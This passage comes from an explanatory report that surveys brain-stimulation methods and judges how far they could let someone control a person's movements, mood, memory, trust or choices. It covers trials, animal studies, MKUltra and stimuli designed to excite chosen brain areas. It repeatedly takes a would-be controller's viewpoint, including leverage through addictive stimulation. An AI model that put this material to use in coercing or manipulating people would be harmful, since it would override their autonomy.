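The main difficulty is the skull, as it is for ultrasound imaging. To address this, Martin, Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Ultrasound system for precise neuromodulation of human deep brain circuits*, used a water-filled helmet with 256 separately controlled sources. Software uses a CT scan of the person's skull to work out when each source should send its wave. The focus is 1.3 millimetres wide and 3.4 millimetres long, with a volume of about 3 cubic millimetres. Simpler devices with a single small source have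 a focal volume about 1,000 times as large.

A focus that small is easy to misplace. Each volunteer wore a mask fitted to their face and neck, but the target still shifted by an average of 1.5 millimetres between sessions, more than the width of the beam, so the team re-aimed the beam before stimulating. In tests with human skulls, the focus was within 0.9 millimetres of the planned position and the pressure within 21% of the planned value.

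The team aimed at the left lateral geniculate nucleus, a relay for signals from the eyes with a volume of only about 80 cubic millimetres. Seven volunteers watched a flashing checkerboard in an fMRI scanner. During stimulation, activity rose in the visual cortex on the stimulated side and did not change on the other side. In three of the volunteers, the team also aimed at a different part of the thalamus, about 23 millimetres away, which had no effect on the visual cortex. The voxels were too large to show the change at the focus, so the evidence that the beam hit its target is indirect.

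The team also gave four of the volunteers short pulses five times a second for 80 seconds. This time, activity in the visual cortex fell and stayed lower for at least 40 minutes. The effect was no longer significant after more than two hours. Martin and colleagues had not known whether these pulses would raise or lower activity, because earlier studies of the same pattern had found both. So researchers who can target a structure can't always predict what stimulating it will do.

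A larger study, *Dose-dependent ultrasound neuromodulation of the human brain* (Kop, Mohammadjavadi and colleagues, September 2026), targeted the same nucleus in 24 healthy adults and used MRI to measure how far the ultrasound pushed the tissue. This time the scans showed increased activity in the nucleus itself and in the part of the visual cortex connected to the stimulated spot. People whose tissue moved further had larger effects. The intensity that a computer simulation predicted for each person was not significantly related to either the movement or the brain response. Researchers who rely on such simulations alone may therefore know little about how strong a dose each person is getting.

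Other ultrasound devices have 128 or 256 sources, and *Translational prospectives for deep brain stimulation and low-intensity focused ultrasound neuromodulation* describes one that Attune Neurosciences designed for home use. US and European regulators have not approved low-intensity ultrasound for treating psychiatric or neurological conditions, but they do allow far stronger ultrasound that heats and destroys a small part of the thalamus to relieve tremor.

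### Light and altered genes

Optogenetics can affect one type of neuron without affecting its neighbours, which none of the methods above can do. It relies on channelrhodopsin, a protein that a single-celled alga uses to swim towards light. Blue light opens a channel in the protein, and charged particles flow into the cell. Researchers typically put the gene for this protein, or a related one, into a virus that carries it into neurons. They can add a genetic switch so that only one type of cell makes the protein. A flash of light then makes those cells fire, and related proteins let light silence them instead.

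Karl Deisseroth's team first triggered spikes this way in rat neurons in 2005, and the method worked in living mice two years later. In October 2026, Deisseroth, Peter Hegemann and Georg Nagel won the Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine for this work, according to Xinhua's *Why 2026 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine awards optogenetics* (2026).

In people, the method has advanced furthest in the eye. Retinitis pigmentosa is an inherited disease that destroys the retina's light-detecting cells but often spares the ganglion cells, which send signals to the brain. An international team made the ganglion cells sensitive to light in ten blind patients, who then wore goggles that projected bright light into the eye. *Optogenetic therapy shows safe step forward in vision restoration* (2026), from IOB, the Basel eye institute that helped lead the trial, reports that the treatment was safe in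 all ten. Six became meaningfully more sensitive to light, and several got better at finding objects or doorways, but none regained normal sight.

Nanoscope Therapeutics (2026) announced in September that the US Food and Drug Administration had agreed to review its optogenetic therapy for the same disease. The company says the treatment improved patients' vision in a randomised trial, but the agency has not yet approved it.

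The eye is an easy place to start for optogenetics because its cornea and lens let light in. *Two Decades of Optogenetic Tools* lists four companies with clinical trials, all in the retina, and nobody appears to have reported using optogenetics in the brain of a living person. Singaravel's 2026 review of brain diseases, *Optogenetics in neurobiology and neurodegenerative disorders*, calls the method investigational. To use it in the brain, doctors would have to deliver the gene for a light-sensitive protein safely to enough of the right cells and get light deep into tissue that scatters it, probably through an implant. These proteins mostly come from microbes, so the immune system may attack cells that make them (*Transforming healthcare through in-body bioelectronic systems*).

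### Drugs

A drug that enters the brain from the blood can reach almost every part of the brain within minutes. Some drugs mimic a neurotransmitter or block its receptors. Others change how long the neurotransmitter stays in the synapse, as many antidepressants do with serotonin. Diazepam strengthens GABA's effect, so neurons in many areas become harder to excite and the person feels calmer and sleepier.

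Neurons with very different functions can have the same kind of receptor, so drugs tend to have widespread side effects, as Singaravel notes. A doctor can choose which receptor to affect and how strongly, but not where in the brain. Drugs also act far too slowly to control the timing of individual spikes.

Ultrasound may eventually let doctors choose where in the brain a drug acts. At intermediate intensities, and with tiny bubbles injected into the blood, it can temporarily open the barrier that keeps many drugs out of the brain. A drug that normally can't cross this barrier would then enter mainly where the beam was focused. Even there, it would affect every cell that had the right receptors.

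### Comparing reach

The figures in the table are approximate. A treatment's benefits can also last longer than its direct effect on neurons.

| Method | Depth | Volume affected | Duration of effect | Surgery or gene transfer | Stage of human use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBS | Any | About 5–8 mm³ at typical currents, plus passing fibres | Mostly while switched on | Surgery | Routine for movement disorders |
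| TMS | Mostly outer cortex | Field about 2 cm wide | Under a second for one pulse; often up to an hour after many | Neither | Approved for depression and migraine |
| Scalp currents | Surface and deep areas | Large parts of the brain, weakly | During use and sometimes for an hour or so after | Neither | Widely used in research |
| Temporal interference | Can favour deep areas | Broad, with no sharp edge | Poorly known | Neither | Early research |
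| Focused ultrasound | Deep | About 3 mm³ at best | During use and for 40 minutes or more after | Neither | Research at low intensity |
| Optogenetics | As far as light reaches | Only altered cells in the light | Milliseconds per flash, but the altered gene can last for years | Gene transfer, and probably surgery for the brain | Trials in the eye |
| Drugs | Whole brain | All cells with the right receptors | Usually hours | Neither | Routine |

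### Changing chosen synapses

No existing method can change chosen individual synapses in a living person. The ultrasound helmet's target of 3 cubic millimetres is one of the smallest anyone has reached in a human brain without surgery. At the densities reported for temporal cortex, that volume would contain about 77,000 neurons and 1.6 billion synapses. An implanted needle can use a much smaller current than DBS and affect less tissue, but it still activates whichever axons are close.

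Stimulation can change many synapses at once. Martin and colleagues cite an experiment in mice in which ultrasound aimed at the lateral geniculate nucleus weakened the synapses between the thalamus and the visual cortex. A similar change might explain why activity in their volunteers' visual cortex stayed low after the ultrasound stopped. But it would affect the whole pathway, and the experimenter could not choose which synapses within it to weaken.

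Optogenetics is the most precise method in animals, where researchers can aim light at single neurons or even parts of them. Even if researchers could make a single human neuron fire at will, that would affect thousands of synapses.

### Telling real effects from false ones

People who expect a device to make them calmer or more alert often feel that way even if it does nothing. Researchers therefore compare real stimulation with a sham, an imitation that is supposed to look, sound and feel the same.

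A good sham is difficult to make because people can often hear or feel the real stimulation. A TMS coil clicks loudly and taps the scalp, and it can make facial muscles twitch. Scalp currents cause tingling or itching, so a typical sham turns the current on for half a minute and then fades it out. Pulsed ultrasound can produce an audible sound. In *Targeting central thalamus with transcranial ultrasound reduces arousal in healthy volunteers*, researchers made a sham by putting a pad between the device and the head. The pad absorbed the beam but let volunteers hear and feel the device as usual.

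The simplest check is to ask people which condition they think they had. If 40 people guess, about 20 should be right by chance, and 27 or more will be right only about 2% of the time. When many more than half guess correctly, some of the apparent effect of stimulation may come from their expectations. The people who run the sessions and score the results should not know the condition either. In Martin and colleagues' first experiment, only the volunteers did not know the condition, whereas Kop and colleagues' study was double-blind.

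A sham can also fail by affecting the brain. *Is sham cTBS real cTBS?* examines whether this happens with a common pattern of repeated magnetic pulses, and notes that animal neurons can respond to fields below 1 volt per metre. If the sham has a real effect, the study will underestimate the effect of the full treatment. It is often better to compare the treatment with stimulation of a different part of the brain at the same strength, as both ultrasound teams did.

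Differences between people can hide an effect or make a few people's results look typical. TMS operators usually find the pulse strength that makes a hand twitch, then use it elsewhere on the head. In one of Numssen and colleagues' volunteers, an area close to the motor cortex needed 146% of that strength to receive the same field, because of anatomical differences. Calculating the field for each person and target removes much of this variation, but it doesn't account for how sensitive each area is or what the person is doing when the pulse arrives.

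### Safety limits

Doctors usually set the DBS current by raising it until symptoms improve, then checking how much higher it can go before side effects begin. In the study of segmented leads, when current flowed in all directions, the median current that produced a benefit was 1.2 milliamps, and side effects began at 2.7 milliamps. Between those two levels, the activated volume grew from 8.2 to 22 cubic millimetres. Current that reaches neighbouring fibres can cause tingling, slurred speech or muscle contractions. Someone trying to control a person by exceeding the side-effect threshold would therefore affect more of the brain, but less selectively. Implanting the lead also carries a small risk of bleeding or infection.

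TMS and direct stimulation of the cortex can both trigger seizures. Seizures are rare with TMS when operators follow the guidelines, which limit the strength and number of pulses and require extra care with people who have epilepsy. A warning sign is a twitch that spreads to other muscles or continues after the pulses stop.

The main dangers of ultrasound are heat, especially in the skull, and gas bubbles that form in the tissue and damage it. An international consortium publishes limits for low-intensity use. The dose in the brain can differ greatly from the simulated one, so researchers can stay within those limits more easily if they measure what the beam is doing. MRI can detect heating during a session, but a device for home use would have to rely on conservative settings or its own sensors.

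## Changing movement, mood, memory and choice by stimulation

Changing someone's brain activity is of little use to a controller unless the person then does, feels or wants what the controller intended. Much of the evidence comes from surgeons, who often stimulate the brains of awake patients to find the areas they must avoid cutting. They can produce simple movements fairly reliably, but effects on feelings, memories and decisions are much harder to predict.

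### Movements, sensations and urges

In 1874 Robert Bartholow, an American doctor, made a patient's muscles contract by putting electrodes into her brain, according to *Understanding Variable Motor Responses to Direct Electrical Stimulation*. Wilder Penfield, a neurosurgeon in Montreal, later mapped such effects in hundreds of patients. Current in the motor cortex made a hand close or a leg jerk, and current in the areas for touch or sight produced tingling or flashes of light. His patients didn't feel that they had made the movements, and typically told him that he had caused them.

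A surgeon can therefore make a person perform an act by stimulating the brain, but only a very simple one. Nobody appears to have used stimulation to produce anything like signing a contract, which takes a long series of movements, each adjusted to the pen and the paper.

Patients notice nothing when most sites in the brain are stimulated. In *Intrinsic network architecture predicts the effects elicited by intracranial electrical stimulation*, Fox, Baek and colleagues (2020) analysed 1,537 sites in 67 epilepsy patients. A neurologist raised the current at each site until the patient noticed something or the current reached the safe limit. Patients noticed an effect at 37% of the sites, including 55% of those in areas for movement and touch but only 21% of those in the default mode network, which is most active when people daydream or remember their past. In 116 sham trials, which used no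 current, patients reported an effect 11 times, and one person gave five of those reports, so most of the effects reported with the current on were probably real.

The very front of the brain, which is important for planning, was among the least responsive areas. Raccah, Block and Fox note in *Does the Prefrontal Cortex Play an Essential Role in Consciousness?* that Penfield never reported any effect there except movement. Patients may have missed subtle changes. But a plan probably depends on activity in many places at once, so a burst of current at one site may be too crude to alter it noticeably.

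Artificial sensations can be useful even when crude. Nathan Copeland, a paralysed man, felt the grip of a handshake when sensors in a robotic hand triggered electrodes in his brain, according to Quanta Magazine's *Can Machines Control Our Brains?*. In August 2026, UCSB Computer Science's *AI Closed the Loop on a Vision Implant* described software that adapts stimulation of the visual cortex to the way one blind participant's brain responds. Stimulating the cortex rarely causes pain. *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain* cites a study in which only 60 of 4,160 stimulations did so.

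Stimulation can also make people want to move. In 1991 Itzhak Fried and colleagues found that weak current in the supplementary motor area, which helps prepare movements, gave patients an urge to move a particular part of the body. Stronger current at the same place made that part move, according to *Consciousness, decision making, and volition*. The patients found these urges hard to resist and not fully their own.

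In 2009, Michel Desmurget and colleagues produced a more natural-seeming desire by stimulating the brains of seven patients during surgery to remove tumours. Current in the parietal cortex, towards the back of the brain, made patients want to move an arm, a foot or their lips (Yong, 2009, *Electrical stimulation produces feelings of free will*). With more current, they believed they had moved, although recordings from their muscles showed no activity. When the surgeons stimulated the premotor cortex, patients moved but firmly denied having moved.

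The parietal stimulation made patients want to move but did not make them move, and someone trying to control a person would want both. The desires were also only for simple movements, such as licking their lips, and were far less complex than a desire to leave one's husband.

### Determination, elation and impulsiveness

Parvizi, Rangarajan and colleagues (2013), in *The will to persevere induced by electrical stimulation*, describe stimulating the anterior midcingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, in two men with epilepsy. Both men felt their hearts beat harder, sensed trouble ahead and felt determined to get through it. One compared it to riding into a storm. Yong (2013), in *Electric Brain Stimulation Triggers Eye-of-the-Tiger Effect*, reports that neither man felt this on sham trials or when the current went to a spot five millimetres away.

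The stimulation made the men feel determined but did not give them a goal. A general who induced this feeling in a soldier might make him more persistent, but the soldier could apply that persistence to deserting instead of following orders.

In August 2026 the same group published a much larger study, Lyu, Allen and colleagues' *Causal Mapping of Bodily Awareness and Mesoscale Circuit Organization*. It covers 660 sites in 63 people, in the cingulate cortex and an area behind it. Stimulation produced complex feelings, such as determination or floating in space, at 12.7% of the sites, and simple sensations or movements at 15.6%. The team counted only effects that recurred when they stimulated the same site again. But sites a few millimetres apart could produce different feelings or none, and location alone did not explain the difference, so a surgeon who wanted to produce a particular feeling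 would have to try many sites in each patient.

DBS for Parkinson's disease can alter mood for much longer. In 2006 Yasin Temel and colleagues reviewed studies of about 1,400 patients and reported mania, or a milder form of it, in 4%. In 2004 Albert Leentjens and colleagues described an extreme case, in which stimulation relieved a 62-year-old Dutch man's symptoms but made him manic, and he ran up serious debts. With the stimulator off he was rational but bedridden. In that state he chose to have it switched back on and to live in a psychiatric hospital.

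In 2014 Mariska Mantione and colleagues described a man with obsessive-compulsive disorder who became devoted to Johnny Cash's songs after deep brain stimulation (DBS) and lost interest in them when the stimulation stopped. His doctors had not intended this change, and they would not have known how to make him prefer a different singer.

Some Parkinson's patients develop impulse control disorders, such as compulsive gambling, shopping, eating or sex-seeking. *Effects of STN and GPi Deep Brain Stimulation on Impulse Control Disorders* reports that 17 of 159 patients (11%) developed one after DBS surgery. The stimulation may not have caused all of these cases, because drugs that imitate dopamine can have the same effect. *The effect of deep brain stimulation on the non-motor symptoms* reports these disorders in about 15% of all people with Parkinson's and up to 40% of those who take such drugs.

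DBS often lets doctors reduce Parkinson's medication, which can help with impulse control disorders. *Impulsivity and Compulsivity After Subthalamic Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease* (Scherrer, Smith and colleagues, 2020) found that in most studies these disorders became less common after surgery. One large study cited in *Medications, Deep Brain Stimulation, and Other Factors Influencing Impulse Control Disorders* found that they went away in 69% of affected patients.

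Switching the stimulator on and off separates its effects from the drugs' effects. *In Parkinson's disease dopaminergic medication and deep brain stimulation* describes such a test in 20 patients. Stimulation and medication together made them respond more hastily. Neither treatment affected how much evidence the patients gathered before deciding, or how they chose between a small reward now and a larger one later. The combination seems to have affected their self-restraint more than their judgement.

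### Depression

Depression is a good test of whether stimulation can change how someone feels for months, because researchers have compared real treatment with a sham. In some studies without that comparison, up to 90% of patients benefited from deep brain stimulation (DBS), according to *Has Deep Brain Stimulation Shown Its Full Potential in Treatment-Resistant Depression?* (Puke, Rosselet Amoussou and colleagues, 2025).

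Two larger American trials then implanted electrodes in every patient but at first switched them on in only some, without telling patients which group they were in. The first, published in 2015, had 30 patients and defined a response as a fall of at least half in the symptom score. After 16 weeks, 20% of patients with active stimulation had responded, compared with 14% of the others. The second, published in 2017, had 90 patients and defined a response as a fall of at least 40%. After six months, 20% of the 60 patients with active stimulation had responded, compared with 17% of the other 30. Both trials stopped early after interim analyses showed no significant difference, according to *Emerging Neural Recording and Neurostimulation Technologies Based on Brain–Computer Interface*.

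These results don't prove that DBS has no effect on depression. The difference in the second trial was about 3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −13 to +20, so a moderate benefit is still possible. About half of the patients in that trial had responded after two years. In *Symptom specific deep brain stimulation for depression* (2025), Figee, Riva Posse and Mayberg, who all work on DBS for depression, cite a similar proportion among 275 patients from several studies. They argue that such lasting improvement is impressive in people who had been ill for so long. DBS may take more than six months to work. But by then the patients knew that their stimulators were on, and nobody knows how many would have recovered without stimulation.

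A Dutch trial led by Isidoor Bergfeld avoided part of this problem. Doctors first spent months finding the best settings for each of 25 patients, and ten responded. Sixteen patients then went through periods with the stimulator on and off without knowing which was which. Their average symptom score was 13.6 with stimulation and 23.1 without it. DBS seems to relieve depression in some people, but doctors can't yet tell in advance which patients it will help.

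Researchers are now trying to adapt the treatment to each patient. In 2021 Katherine Scangos and colleagues described a woman whose implant detected a pattern of amygdala activity that accompanied her worst symptoms and responded with a short burst of stimulation elsewhere in her brain. Her depression lifted within months, but she was only one patient, and the improvement could have had other causes. *Adaptive neuromodulation dialogues* describes the continuing trial, in which patients will receive both this closed-loop stimulation and fixed-schedule stimulation at different times, without knowing which is which.

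The most striking recent claim comes from Zhejiang University in China, which announced its DeepAxtiv system in November 2026. The team first tests several possible targets in each patient, then adjusts the long-term stimulation according to the patient's brain signals. All six patients responded and five recovered almost completely, within one to eight weeks, according to Inside BCI's *Zhejiang University team says its brain implant put five of six patients* (2026). The team puts the usual response rate for DBS at about 54%. If that were also the true rate for DeepAxtiv, the chance of six responses in six patients would be

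0.54⁶ ≈ 2.5%

Luck alone is therefore an unlikely explanation. But the trial had no control group, and the team may have chosen patients who were especially likely to benefit. The patients also received a lot of attention and had reason to expect a breakthrough. One woman's symptoms changed markedly when the team switched off her stimulator and eased when they switched it on again. That is better evidence, but Inside BCI points out that no one has reported hiding from her whether the stimulator was on.

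Intensive magnetic stimulation has done better in a controlled trial. Nolan Williams's group at Stanford used brain scans to choose each patient's target and compressed a course of treatment that normally lasts weeks into five days. In their 2022 trial, 12 of 14 patients (86%) responded at some point in the following four weeks, compared with 4 of 15 (27%) who received sham stimulation. Symptoms almost disappeared at some point in 11 of the 14, compared with 2 of the 15. The trial was small and was stopped early because the results were so good, which tends to exaggerate an effect, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

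Relieving depression shifts a patient's mood in a direction she wants, but it doesn't determine what she does with her energy once she recovers, such as whether she goes back to work or leaves her job. Electrical stimulation also isn't always the best way to change how a patient feels. *Treatment-resistant depression with poor response to deep brain stimulation improves with psychotherapy* (Fang, Kang and Zhang, 2025) describes two people who responded poorly to deep brain stimulation and then improved greatly with psychotherapy.

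### Memory

In 1934 Penfield stimulated the temporal lobe of a 14-year-old girl, who cried out that a crowd of people was shouting at her. When he questioned her, she said she could hear her mother and brothers. Penfield came to believe that the brain keeps a permanent record of experience and that his electrode had started to replay it.

Sjöberg (2022), in *Brain stimulation and elicited memories*, counts about 112 patients with similar experiences in the published literature, but suggests that many of their memories may be false. On this view, the current produces a vague sound or image that the patient mistakes for a memory. Patients who reported hearing music or voices from the past had almost always received current near the part of the brain that processes sound. The surgeon's questions may also have helped shape the memory, since the girl mentioned her family only after Penfield asked.

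The old cases cannot settle the matter because no one recorded the original events. In controlled tests, though, researchers know what the patient saw. Sjöberg describes an experiment in which patients looked at faces or slanted lines and later had to pick them out. Stimulating the upper temporal lobe while they chose made them more likely to "remember" faces or lines they had not seen. The stimulation increased errors, but it did not let the experimenters give a patient a memory they had chosen.

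Attempts to improve memory have had mixed results. In 2012 Nanthia Suthana and colleagues reported that stimulating the entorhinal area, which supplies the hippocampus with much of its input, helped a few patients learn their way around a virtual town. In 2016 Joshua Jacobs and colleagues tested 49 patients and found that stimulating the same area or the hippocampus made memory worse.

Timing may explain part of the difference. Youssef Ezzyat and colleagues (2018) trained a decoder to detect when a patient was about to fail to learn a word, and stimulated the side of the temporal lobe only at those moments. The 25 patients became about 15% more likely to recall the words. The same year, Robert Hampson and colleagues reported a larger gain of about 35% in a small group of patients. They recorded the hippocampus during successful learning, modelled how activity passed from one part of it to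 the next, and then stimulated it in a similar pattern.

In 2024 that group tried to strengthen memory for a particular category of picture, such as animals or buildings. Memory changed noticeably in about 22% of cases, and sometimes it got worse. This is closer to influencing what someone remembers, but the patients were still learning pictures they actually saw.

### Trust

Oxytocin, a hormone involved in childbirth and in bonding between parents and children, seemed for a while to make people trust strangers, an effect that a manipulator could exploit. In 2005 Michael Kosfeld and colleagues had men inhale either oxytocin or a placebo before playing a game with real money. One player, the investor, could send money to a stranger. The experimenters tripled the amount, and the stranger could then return some of it or keep it all. Of the 29 investors given oxytocin, 13 sent everything, compared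 with 6 of the 29 given the placebo.

If oxytocin had no effect, chance would still produce a gap of at least seven people in its favour about one time in 20. In 2020 Carolyn Declerck and colleagues repeated the experiment with 677 people, after publishing their methods and planned analysis in advance. Oxytocin did not increase trust. The team found a hint of an effect in people who were unusually distrustful to begin with, but only by looking through the data afterwards. Because small studies have already been misleading, any claim that a chemical makes people compliant should be backed by a study of that size.

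### Planted memories and steered animals

Researchers have achieved far more precise effects in animals. In 2013 Steve Ramirez, Xu Liu and colleagues gave mice a false fear memory in three steps:

1. A mouse explored a harmless box. The team had altered its genes so that the hippocampal neurons active at that time would start making a light-sensitive protein.
2. In a different box, light reactivated those neurons while the mouse received electric shocks to its feet.
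3. The mouse went back to the first box and froze in fear, although nothing bad had ever happened to it there.

The mouse now behaved as if it believed something false that the experimenters had chosen. They had created this false memory by linking a real memory of a box to a real shock. In 2019 Gisella Vetere and colleagues created a memory in mice without using a real smell or a real reward. They activated the neurons for a certain smell together with neurons that signal reward, and the mice were later attracted to the real smell, which they had never encountered. The researchers could do this because biologists already knew which cells in a mouse's nose and brain respond to that smell.

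Also in 2019, two American teams triggered behaviour in mice by stimulating small sets of visual neurons. The mice had learned to lick a spout when they saw one pattern of stripes and to hold back when they saw another. The teams recorded which neurons responded to each pattern, then used light to activate some of them. Stimulating a couple of dozen neurons, and in some tests only two, could make a mouse lick as if it had seen the first pattern. The mice needed altered neurons, a glass window in the skull and long training, and the light triggered a habit they already had.

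*The Myth of Mind Control* (Horgan, 2004) describes the most famous case, in which researchers in Brooklyn used a laptop to steer rats through an obstacle course in 2002. They signaled which way to turn by stimulating the brain area for the left or right whiskers, and stimulated a reward pathway when the rat obeyed. The rats even crossed brightly lit open spaces, which they normally avoid.

The operator chose the route, and the rat worked out where to put its feet. The method relied on the rat's own intelligence, much as a swindler relies on his victim's. But the rat had to learn the signals first, and it followed one instruction at a time. A man with the same implant would feel a touch on his left hand, then pleasure if he turned left. He could work out what was happening and decide to turn right.

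Whether he would keep refusing depends on how strong the reward is. *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry* reports that rats will endure shocks to reach a lever that stimulates this pathway, and may press it for 24 hours or more, until they collapse from exhaustion. People can also become dependent on brain stimulation. In 1986 Russell Portenoy and colleagues described a woman with an electrode implanted for pain who stimulated herself all day and neglected her family and her hygiene. Someone who controlled the switch might have had the kind of power over her that a drug dealer has over an addict. Controlling a person this way seems more plausible than doing it by triggering separate acts, though there is no good evidence that anyone has used it to make a person pursue chosen goals for long.

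### Delgado, Heath and MKUltra

José Delgado, a neuroscientist at Yale, made the boldest claims for brain stimulation. In 1963 he stood in a Spanish bullring and stopped a charging bull by pressing a button on a radio transmitter, which activated electrodes in the bull's brain. He presented this as control over aggression. The psychologist Elliot Valenstein, who studied the evidence, argued that the current had forced the bull to turn to one side, which would stop its charge even if it was still angry.

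Delgado also implanted electrodes in psychiatric patients. Horgan writes that Delgado could jerk their limbs and bring on euphoria, terror or rage. One patient tried to keep his hand open while Delgado made it close, and gave up, saying "I guess, Doctor, that your electricity is stronger than my will." Another turned his head and looked around whenever he was stimulated, and always gave a reason, such as looking for his slippers. His case is more unsettling because he thought he had chosen to move, though Delgado had produced only the turn of the head and not the reason the patient gave for it.

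Delgado advocated using such methods to build a "psychocivilized society", but he dismissed fears that governments would turn citizens into robots, because the technology was too crude and unreliable. His assessment was fairer than some later accounts. For example, Quanta Magazine writes that he could suppress mental illnesses in an instant, but no controlled trial ever showed that.

Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University in New Orleans, implanted electrodes in dozens of patients from 1950. He reported that stimulating an area deep in the front of the brain produced intense pleasure. In 1972 he and Charles Moan claimed to have made a gay man heterosexual by combining such stimulation with pornography and a paid encounter with a woman. When the man could stimulate himself by pressing a button, he did so up to 1,500 times in a three-hour session, and he protested when the researchers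 took the button away.

The pleasure seems to have been real, but the change of orientation is much more doubtful, because the researchers recorded in their own follow-up that he had sex with men again within the year. The study also had only one patient and no comparison, and he knew what his doctors hoped for. It was cruel, and it offers no good evidence that stimulation can replace one lasting desire with another.

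In 1953 the US Central Intelligence Agency began MKUltra, a secret programme to find ways of controlling people. It funded at least 149 projects, many of them on drugs, and gave people LSD without their knowledge. Most of the files are gone because the agency's director ordered their destruction in 1973. About 20,000 pages, mainly financial records, were found in 1977 and led to US Senate hearings.

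Ewen Cameron, a psychiatrist in Montreal, received some of the money. He tried to erase patients' habits of thought with drugged sleep and repeated electric shocks, then to replace them with recorded messages played for days. In a follow-up published in 1967, about 60% of patients who had received the intensive shocks still had large gaps in their memory. The treatment did not produce the new personalities that Cameron hoped for.

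Because the files are missing, nobody can rule out that some project worked better than the surviving pages suggest. But Sidney Gottlieb, who ran MKUltra, wrote near the end of his career that such methods were "too unpredictable in their effect on individual human beings" to be useful in operations, and he had little reason to understate their success to his own agency. A technique that reliably controlled people would also have been so valuable that the agency is unlikely to have abandoned it.

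### How much influence each method gives

The table rates the evidence on the four degrees of influence: disturb, bias, direct and control.

| Evidence | Highest degree reached | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Movements in awake patients | Direct | Brief, simple acts |
| Urges and determination | Bias | The wish is for a simple movement, or has no object |
| DBS and magnetic stimulation for depression | Bias | Changes mood without choosing its object |
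| DBS side effects | Bias | Nobody chose the new behaviour |
| Stimulation during memory tests | Disturb, and sometimes bias | Affects real material or adds random errors |
| Oxytocin and trust | None shown | Failed in a large replication |
| Mice and rats | Direct | Surgery and usually training or altered genes |
| Delgado and Heath | Direct for movements, bias for mood | No dependable effect on lasting desires |
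| MKUltra and Cameron | Disturb | Unpredictable and often destructive |

Nobody appears to have implanted a chosen belief or a lasting goal in a person by stimulating the brain. Penfield wrote in 1975, after a career operating on awake patients, that he had found no place in the cortex where stimulation would make someone believe or decide something. The closest results come from mice that feared a harmless box or liked an unfamiliar smell after brain stimulation.

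The neuroscientist Timothy Buschman told Quanta Magazine that the obstacle to inserting a thought is biological. He would know which brain area to target but not which neuron, because the same neuron does different things in different people. He also calculated that 300 neurons, each either on or off, have 2³⁰⁰ possible states, more than the number of atoms in the known universe.

That number is less of an obstacle than it sounds, because an experimenter doesn't have to search through all the states. In the experiments that made mice lick, the teams recorded which neurons responded to real stripes and then reactivated some of them. In principle, someone could do the same with a thought a person has already had. There would be no such pattern to record for a belief the person has never held, so a controller would have to work one out for that particular brain.

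## Influencing people through images, sounds and words

The easiest way to change activity in someone's brain is to show or tell them something, because this requires no device in or on their head. Advertisers and politicians have always done this, mostly by guessing what will work. Researchers can now use a model of the brain to design pictures and sentences that strongly activate an area they choose. Several teams have confirmed the effect in real brains, but nobody appears to have shown that these pictures and sentences change what people believe or choose. There is much better evidence that chatbots can change people's minds by arguing with them.

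### Designing a picture for a brain area

The method relies on an encoding model and usually has four steps:

1. Volunteers look at thousands of pictures while researchers record their brain activity.
2. An existing AI model converts each picture into a list of numbers that describe its content, and software learns to predict the chosen area's response from those numbers.
3. A search program looks for pictures with a very high predicted response. It can pick them from a large collection, or start with one picture and keep any change that raises the prediction.
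4. Researchers show the winning pictures to people or animals and measure the real response.

The encoding model is often just a weighted sum,

predicted response = *w*₁*f*₁ + *w*₂*f*₂ + … + *b*

where the *f*s are the numbers that describe the picture and the *w*s are weights fitted to the recordings.

Step 4 is essential because a picture can rank first out of a million either because the brain responds strongly to it or because the model overestimates the response. If the model's errors vary as much as the true responses do, about half of the top picture's apparent advantage will be error. The real effect is therefore usually smaller than predicted, and sometimes absent.

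### Tests in monkeys

In *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis*, Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019) showed macaque monkeys artificial images designed to control neural activity at electrode sites in V4, an area that processes shapes and textures. The images made the targeted sites fire about 40% more on average than natural images did. The researchers also partly succeeded in activating one site while keeping its neighbours quiet.

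Those images looked nothing like ordinary scenes, but Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, changed photographs in ways that are nearly impossible to see. On the first day they showed a monkey more than 10,000 photographs and recorded from about ten sites in its inferior temporal cortex, which helps recognise objects. Overnight they fitted a model to that monkey's responses and used it to alter new photographs, which they showed the monkey the next day.

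The altered photographs shifted activity in the intended direction by 2.7 standard deviations on average, compared with about four for a site's whole normal range. The unintended shift was less than half as large. One site, which picked up several neurons, normally produced between 54 and 294 spikes a second, depending on the photograph, but averaged 514 with the altered versions.

This is precise for a method that works through the eyes, but the team had to put electrodes in each monkey's brain to build the model. Ten sites are also very few in an area with about 10 million neurons. In simulations, no single pattern worked when added to every photograph, so software would have to calculate a new change for everything the monkey looked at. Gaziv and colleagues suggest that augmented-reality glasses could eventually do this.

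The researchers did not test whether the monkeys saw anything different. They point out that many patterns of activity may correspond to the same perception, so even a large change in the neurons might make little difference to the animal.

### Sentences that excite or quieten the language areas

Tuckute, Sathe and colleagues (2024), in *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models*, applied the method to people. Five volunteers read 1,000 six-word sentences in an fMRI scanner. The researchers fitted a model that predicted the average response of the language areas in the left half of the brain. They then used it to search about 1.8 million other sentences and picked 250 with the highest predicted responses and 250 with the lowest.

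Three new volunteers then read these sentences mixed in with the original ones. Compared with the originals, the response was 86% higher for the first group of sentences and 98% lower for the second. When four other people read sentences of the same kind in blocks, the response was only 13% higher and 57% lower, so the size of the effect depends a lot on how researchers measure it. The model predicted average responses much better than responses to single sentences. For the original sentences, its predictions had a correlation of 0.30 with the new volunteers' responses, which accounts for about 9% of the variation.

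The sentences chosen to excite the language areas included "Turin loves me not, nor will," and those chosen to quieten them included "We were sitting on the couch." The areas responded most to surprising, slightly odd sentences, probably because these take more effort to understand. The sentence about Turin increased activity in people's language areas, but there is no reason to think it changed their opinion of Turin.

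### Pictures for the amygdala, and videos

Someone trying to manipulate people might be more interested in the amygdala, which is involved in fear and other emotions. In *NeuroVolve*, Chen, Jamison and colleagues (2025) designed pictures to raise or lower its activity. They built their models from the Natural Scenes Dataset, a set of brain scans that many researchers also use to reconstruct images from brain activity. One model guided the search for pictures and a separate one checked the results, which makes the first model's mistakes less likely to go unnoticed.

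Six new volunteers saw 325 pictures twice each in a scanner. Of these, 65 were designed to raise amygdala activity and 65 to lower it. The rest were ordinary photographs predicted to produce a high, low or neutral response.

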